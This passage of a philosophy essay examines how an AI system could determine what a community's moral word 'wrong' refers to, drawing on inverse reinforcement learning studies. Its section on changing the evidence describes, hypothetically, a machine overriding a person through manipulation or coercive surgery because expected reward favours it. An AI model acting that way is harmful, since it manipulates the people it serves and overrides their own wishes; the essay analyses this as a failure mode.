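A realist can answer that reasons fix what words refer to, while reasons* fix something else, which we can call reference*. The starred interpreters make true claims about reference*, and these don't conflict with our claims about reference. Dogramaci gives a similar answer about moral concepts. He thinks each community's moral word may well refer to the property the community typically applies it to, which would be U in Utilitas and K in Kantopia. Someone might then worry that we could easily have ended up with the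 wrong moral concepts. Dogramaci replies that the theory of content already settles what "wrong" means in that worry, and that there is no deeper question to ask. Eklund calls this reaction complacent, and Dogramaci accepts the label.

The realist could instead deny that these interpreters have a different concept. If "reason*" guides them exactly as "reason" guides us, then by an argument like Williams's it refers to reasons, and they have false beliefs about what reasons there are. But they can apply their own procedure to our word "reason" and conclude that we have been talking about reasons*. Each standard is supported when we judge by that same standard, so this support doesn't justify choosing one over the other.

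Schroeter and Schroeter reject referential normativity because they think a word's normative role contains too little to fix a referent. An interpreter who knows the role knows how a judgement affects someone's motives, emotions and actions. He is supposed to derive from this a single property that every possible act either has or lacks. He must rule out that the word only expresses an attitude, that its referent shifts with context, and that it refers to a property nothing has.

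They also require the referent to help explain how the person reasons. To explain Theresa May's decisions as prime minister, we must assume that she was at least partly right about what counted as Brexit. An interpretation on which "Brexit" referred to the number three would be useless, however strongly the word motivated her. If the same is true of "wrong", an interpreter should attend to how the citizen classifies acts as well as how she blames people.

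Williams has a partial reply, because he does not derive the property from the role alone. He also uses facts about which property makes the role reasonable, and he considers the rest of the speaker's thinking when he compares interpretations overall. But an interpreter who uses reasons* instead of reasons gets a different property from the same role, and the role alone does not determine which of the two to use.

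### Whether the problem is about reference at all

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, thinks the underlying problem concerns action. He grants the philosopher Timothy Williamson, whose book he is responding to, that there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. But he argues that for any sense of "ought", there is another property, ought-twin, that gives different verdicts. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, but ought-twin not to. Someone who knows both facts still has to decide whether to kill the one. Learning which of the two properties the English word "ought" refers to would not help her, even if the corresponding word in every possible community had to refer to the same property.

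Clarke-Doane uses an example from Eklund to argue against the suggestion that she should follow the more natural property. If one community's word "tasty" picked out a more natural chemical property than another's, this would not show that the first community had better taste. And if "natural" is a normative word, we can define a twin of it, "natural-twin", and ask which of the two to follow. He thinks that denying that there are any twin properties doesn't help either, because she could still ask whether to be guided by the one remaining normative property.

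A realist might object that no decision remains, because to know what one ought to do is to settle what to do. Clarke-Doane asks whether "settles" here describes a fact. If it does, there is also an alternative relation, settling-twin, and the person deciding can ask which relation to go by. If it expresses a commitment, then something other than knowledge has answered her question. He concludes that only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, if they identify the question of what one ought to do with the question of what to do and treat the second as more basic.

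The realist may doubt that the existence of settling-twin opens a real question, since the existence of reference* did not seem to make it unclear what a word refers to. But the cases differ in a way that helps Clarke-Doane, because a word can both refer to K and refer* to U, while nobody can both kill the one person and spare him.

If Clarke-Doane is right, reasons* do not refute Williams's account of reference, because no theory of reference could settle what to do. But his argument also weakens the case for stability. The citizen of Utilitas and the Kantopian cannot both get their way about killing one innocent person to save many, so they disagree about what to do even if they use "wrong" to refer to different properties. Our sense that they disagree may be a response to this practical conflict. If so, it is poor evidence that they refer to the same property.

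### How this compares with choosing a planner

The choice between reasons and reasons* has the same form as the choice between a planner and its negative. If we replace reasons with reasons* and K with U, everything the citizen says and does stays the same, just as the woman's policy did when we flipped the signs. Naturalness does not clearly favour either standard, and each group of interpreters can exclude the other's standard only by relying on its own. By the test of recurrence, the gap has returned one level up, and the premise that closes it there is no better supported than its rival.

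However, we can raise the same difficulty for any theory of content, and for words other than "wrong". If someone says that words refer to whatever causes us to use them, we can invent a relation that counts only causes before a certain date and ask why that isn't reference. We can also imagine interpreters who hold that 500 green emeralds are a reason* to believe that all emeralds are grue. In the puzzle about the woman's wants, there is a fact about what she wants, so the interpreter's favoured reading of her could be false. Williams recognises no such further fact about what the citizen means, so the choice of standard looks more like a general question about what reference is than a second no-free-lunch result.

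Moral words still have one problem that colour words don't. People who conclude that all emeralds are grue will expect those first observed after time T to be blue, and will be surprised when they turn out to be green. Someone who blames people according to reasons* won't be surprised in this way. If we tried to argue her out of it, she would weigh our arguments by reasons* too.

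## Using the standard without knowing the moral truth

Suppose we set reasons* aside, build an AI system that accepts Williams's standard, and ask it which property "wrong" refers to in Utilitas. It can watch the citizens indefinitely and ask them anything, but it doesn't know whether Kant or the utilitarians are right about morality.

### How far the system can get

The system can work in three steps:

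1. Establish the word's role. It checks that judging an act "wrong" leads citizens to blame whoever did it, and that judging an act "not wrong" leads them to withhold blame. It also checks that a good argument could change their moral theory, as it could change Sally's but not Suzy's.
2. State Williams's premises about which judgements lead a reason-responsive person to blame someone, and which lead her to withhold blame.
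3. Rank the candidates by how reasonable each would make the citizens' blame.

The first step is mostly psychology, once the system can recognise blame. The second needs only premises that a Kantian and a utilitarian can share. The third requires the system to determine whether every act with a given property is wrong and whether every act without it is permissible. These are ethical questions, and Williams's argument can't settle them, because it is equally valid whatever wrongness is. A system that starts from Kant's theory will conclude that "wrong" refers to K (violating the categorical imperative), while one that starts from utilitarianism will conclude that it refers to U (failing to maximise pleasure).

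Some candidates are easy to exclude. If the system is sure that robbing a neighbour is wrong, it can reject not-K, because robbery lacks that property. If it is sure that some imprudent acts are innocent, it can reject imprudence. Only the choice between K and U depends on moral questions that thoughtful people dispute.

The system can also translate the citizens' word as "wrong" without making that choice, and report that they disagree with the Kantopians about killing one innocent person to save many. K and U agree on seven of the ten acts, so the system can tell a citizen that she is right about robbery whichever theory is true, but not whether she is right about the comforting lie.

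One requirement for a principled premise was that an interpreter can use it without already knowing the answer. Williams's standard meets this requirement only in part, because the interpreter can use it to work out that the word refers to wrongness, but not which of the two properties wrongness is.

### What the ten verdicts can change

Suppose the system's own moral thinking leaves it 60% confident that wrongness is K and 40% confident that it is U. It then sees the citizen's ten verdicts. All ten match U, and seven of them also match K.

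If the system ignored Williams and assumed that speakers are 90% reliable about whatever their word refers to, the verdicts would favour U by 729 to 1. Starting from 60%, the probability that her word refers to K would fall to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 729) = 0.6 / 292.2, or about 0.2%.

On Williams's standard, her word refers to wrongness whether wrongness is K or U, so the system has to work out which it is. Her verdicts help answer this only if they are evidence about ethics. If her upbringing would have led her to the same verdicts whatever wrongness was, they are not evidence, and the probability of K stays at 60%.

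But perhaps she was more likely to become a utilitarian if utilitarianism is true. Suppose a thoughtful person in her position accepts it 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if Kant was right. Her verdicts are then three times as likely under U as under K, so the probability of K falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 3), which is one third.

| What the system assumes about her verdicts | Odds they give in favour of U | Probability of K afterwards |
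|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable about whatever her word refers to | 729 to 1 | 0.2% |
| Her word refers to wrongness, and her verdicts are no evidence about it | 1 to 1 | 60% |
| Her word refers to wrongness, and her verdicts are weak evidence about it | 3 to 1 | 33% |
| Her word refers to wrongness, and she is 90% reliable about it | 729 to 1 | 0.2% |

The last row shows that Williams's standard does not protect K by itself. Under the standard, what her word refers to doesn't depend on how accurate she is, but the standard doesn't settle how accurate she is likely to be. The system therefore also needs a premise about how well people know moral truths, and again it can't get this premise by counting her mistakes.

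The standard does change how the system should combine evidence from different communities. Suppose it also meets a Kantopian whose ten verdicts all match K. If it assumes that each speaker is 90% reliable about their own word, it becomes 99.9% confident that his word refers to K and remains almost certain that hers refers to U. On Williams's standard, both sets of verdicts are evidence about the same question. If each set favours the theory it matches by 3 to 1, they cancel out and the probability of K returns to 60%.

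The system also has to consider how people came to agree. If five citizens became utilitarians independently, their agreement would favour U by 3⁵, or 243 to 1, and reduce the probability of K to 0.6%. If all five learned the theory from the same teacher, their agreement would count for little more than one citizen's view.

### Learning how people err

Perhaps the system can learn the missing premises from people by working out how they make mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea for choices. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that he underestimated the work. But a machine that assumes he overvalues the immediate future might infer that he enjoys writing late at night. It might then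 delete his draft so that he could write it again.

Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small maps where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve also chose actions with some randomness. The researchers used a neural network to infer each agent's reward from 8,000 demonstrations. They then computed the best behaviour for the inferred reward and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

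| How the method treats the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes that the agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumes that the agent is a noisy chooser | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks where the reward is known | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and reward together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and reward together, without that start | 2.6% |

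A variant of the last method, which adjusted the planner and the reward in turn, scored even lower, at −3.9%. The method that scored 2.6% did so for each of the twelve agents, which suggests that it learned almost nothing about what any of them wanted. Yet it predicted behaviour well. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, against 63.6% for the version that started from a near-perfect planner. But the reward it inferred for that agent earned only 2.6%, against 88.5% for the other version's. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect that a method can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong reward.

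The network was also an imperfect planner. Replacing it with an exact method suited to a perfect planner raised the share for that agent from about 87% to 98.1%. But the exact method earned only 8.7% with an agent who planned equally well but chose noisily. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning people's biases was possible in principle, but that the loss from imperfect networks outweighed the gain. The agents were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well the methods would work on people.

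The successful methods kept the normative assumptions that an agent plans the same way in similar situations, and that either she is close to rational or we know what she wants in some tasks. To apply the last assumption to Utilitas, we could tell the system the moral status of the seven acts on which K and U agree, and let it use them to learn how reliable the citizen is. She is right about all seven. If the system began by treating every rate of reliability as equally likely, it should now give her an 8/11 chance of being right about all three disputed acts and a 1/165 chance of being wrong about all three. This ratio of 120 to 1 in favour of U lowers the probability of K from 60% to 1.2%.

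The calculation assumes she is as reliable about the disputed acts as about the others. But if wrongness is K, her moral theory misjudges exactly the disputed acts. We chose the seven because both theories agree about them, so her success there is no evidence about which theory is true. To infer from her record on easy cases that she is reliable on hard ones, the system needs a premise about the kinds of moral mistake people make.

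### How wrong a model of people can be

The system might manage with a model of human error that is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition of "roughly right". Let g be the process that really turns a person's reward function into behaviour, and let f be the learner's model of that process. If her true reward function is R, a learner with unlimited data settles on some reward function R′ for which

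f(R′) = g(R).

The model is robust to the error if R′ is always equivalent to R for the purpose at hand, for example because both rank all policies in the same order.

The choice between cake and salad shows the difference between harmless and harmful errors. Suppose the learner assumes that the woman's exponent is 2. If it is really 1, the learner will infer a gap in value half as large as the true one, but will still conclude that she prefers cake. If it is −2, the learner will conclude that she prefers salad. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, provided a model would find an equivalent reward if it were correct, an error in the model is harmless exactly when people behave as the model predicts for someone with a reward equivalent to their own.

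The same equation describes the citizen of Utilitas. If a learner assumes that she never makes moral mistakes, but wrongness is actually K, then f(U) = g(K), so the learner infers U. But K and U are not equivalent, since they differ about the comforting lie. To find out whether its model can tolerate her errors, the learner needs some knowledge of g, which it lacked to begin with.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer 2024 study by the same two researchers, argues that no model of people will ever be entirely free of such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. So it is important to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one.

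Errors can also be informative if we know what they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But an observer can infer her preference from this only if he already knows she is an optimist.

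More recent work, such as Xing's study of response times, has not removed the need for such knowledge.

### When the system can change the evidence

A capable system could also influence the people it is trying to interpret. In an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a person's policy includes what she would do after manipulative advertising, or even coercive brain surgery. Suppose a machine could make her pursue a simple goal. We could explain everything she does either by saying that she is still rational and really wants the simple goal in this situation, or by saying that she wants what she always wanted and the machine has overridden her.

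A machine may act on the first account even if it gives that account a low probability. Suppose leaving her alone would earn a reward of 8 on either account. Overriding her would earn 100 on the first account, where she would then want the simple goal, and 0 on the second, where she would not. If the machine gives the first account a probability of 10%, overriding her has an expected reward of 10, which is more than 8, so the machine would override her.

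Similarly, a system that assumed 90% reliability could persuade everyone in Utilitas to condemn comforting lies, and would then have to conclude that their moral word referred to a different property. On Williams's standard, it would have changed their opinions but not what the word referred to.

But a system that accepts Williams's standard may still treat people's verdicts as evidence about ethics, and it must then decide which to count. It should ignore any verdict that it would have led people to no matter what wrongness was, and it can identify some of these just from what caused them. If it persuaded people with arguments, it also has to judge whether the reasoning was good. The citizens' agreement can't settle that, because the arguments produced the agreement.

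### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how much an interpreter can learn from an agent's inner workings. Alice holds two kings. The five shared cards include a third king and two tens, which gives her a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, so based on the cards alone, she has a 99.9% chance of winning. But Bob has been playing as if his hand were very strong.

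Alice decides to call rather than fold. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and think, from his behaviour, that she will probably lose, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot.

We can learn her motive from her program only if we know what its variables stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann add that for a human, we would have to interpret whatever serves as variables in the brain.

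An interpreter could try to work out what a variable means from what changes it. Suppose that one variable falls when Bob looks confident, and that Alice calls when it is below one half. If the variable is her chance of winning, she thinks his confidence means he has strong cards, and she wants to lose. If it is her chance of losing, she thinks his confidence means he is bluffing, and she wants to win. The causes and effects are the same on both readings. If the interpreter rejects the second because confidence is better evidence of a strong hand than of a bluff, he relies on a view about what Alice has reason to believe.

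He can learn more by studying the rest of her program, such as how it treats confident players in other games. But in a reply under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter makes the same objection about human beings. Data from inside a brain also needs interpretation, and the commenter doesn't think the right way to interpret it is an objective fact that a machine could learn.

Examining people's reasoning would still help the system in Utilitas. If it can already identify their beliefs and inferences, it can tell Sally from Suzy even when their verdicts match.

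The standard does not specify what wrongness is. A perfect scan of Sally's brain would show that she believes wrongness is U and how she came to believe it, while a scan of a Kantopian would show that he believes wrongness is K. If moral truths do not depend on what people think, the system could scan everyone in both communities and still need ethics to choose between U and K.

### Modelling what people value and why

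Another approach is to represent both people's choices and the reasons behind them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) begins with the problem that people value many things they never have a chance to choose. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as his health.

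On this account, an outcome's value to a person is how much they value it for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things they value. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 30% to 10%. If having flu is worth −50 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, the vaccine is worth 0.2 × 50, or 10. A utility function could record that she values the vaccine at 10, but not that she values it because she wants to avoid flu.

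The inference is less secure in the other direction. If the system knows only that Miriam values the vaccine at 10, it can't rule out that she instead thinks the vaccine cuts her risk by just 5 percentage points and dreads flu four times as much. The example of Karla, who hoped for a successful career, had the same ambiguity between belief and desire. De Font-Reaulx uses information about a person's other beliefs and values to choose between such explanations. He also assumes that people are roughly rational in how they value things as means to their ends.

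In Utilitas, this method could predict verdicts that nobody has given. If a citizen objects to keeping certain promises because keeping them reduces pleasure, the system can work out what she would say about a promise she has never considered. But de Font-Reaulx treats values as facts about a person's psychology, and he leaves open what a machine should do when those values depend on false beliefs. His example is someone who values smoking only because she thinks it is harmless. If Kant was right, Sally is in a similar position, since she approves of comforting lies because of a false moral theory. The system can check the smoker's belief against medical evidence, but it has no comparable way to check Sally's moral theory.

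In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose, as a general principle, that many of people's apparent mistakes are sensible uses of limited time and mental effort. For example, acting from habit saves the time and effort of planning. They think a machine designed around this assumption might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, unlike one designed only to favor simple explanations.

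The proposal does seem to exclude some absurd accounts, since a person who wanted nothing would have no reason to put effort into complicated behaviour. But the effort of thinking can't by itself exclude the anti-rational chooser, because finding the worst option takes as much work as finding the best. To exclude her, we have to assume that people use their limited resources to get what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they value this assumption because it makes sense of people as rational creatures who sometimes fall short. Their proposal resembles Williams's standard in this respect, though it concerns how people pursue their goals more than which goals are reasonable.

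They also propose a three-stage model of decisions. A person first evaluates her options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs these evaluations against one another where she can, and finally decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may have no overall preference.

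This model could help locate a moral disagreement. A citizen of Utilitas and a Kantopian may agree that the comforting lie is kind and dishonest, and disagree only about how much its dishonesty matters. The model describes how each weighs the two considerations, but it does not show whose weighting is correct.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models learn the conceptual roles of many words by imitating human text. If so, a machine may already be well placed to take the first of the system's three steps, establishing the role of "wrong". For the later steps, the paper recommends formal theories of normative reasoning, such as logics of duty and methods for finding which arguments survive objections. A machine could use these to check long chains of moral reasoning.

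However, a formal theory can only work from the premises it receives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that conflicting premises may support several sets of defensible arguments, and the Kantian and utilitarian arguments about killing one innocent person to save many could each belong to such a set. They also accept that we would ultimately have to test the formal theories against human judgement. The system would then depend again on people being morally reliable, this time in judging principles of reasoning.

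Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines to take more responsibility for such questions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine should try to learn what people want and remain uncertain about it, so that it keeps asking for guidance. Wright and Sparks object that what people want is sometimes not worth pursuing. They argue that a machine should respond to the reasons for and against an end, and that this would explain what it ought to be uncertain about. A system that gives K 60% and U 40% has uncertainty of this kind. To reduce it, the system has to weigh arguments in ethics.

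Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people they affect should negotiate those norms. This still assumes that agreement among those people is the right basis for the norms. But it would let an assistant in Utilitas refuse to tell a comforting lie without first working out whether such lies are wrong. If a citizen then asked whether the lie would have been wrong, the assistant could not find the answer in the agreed norms.
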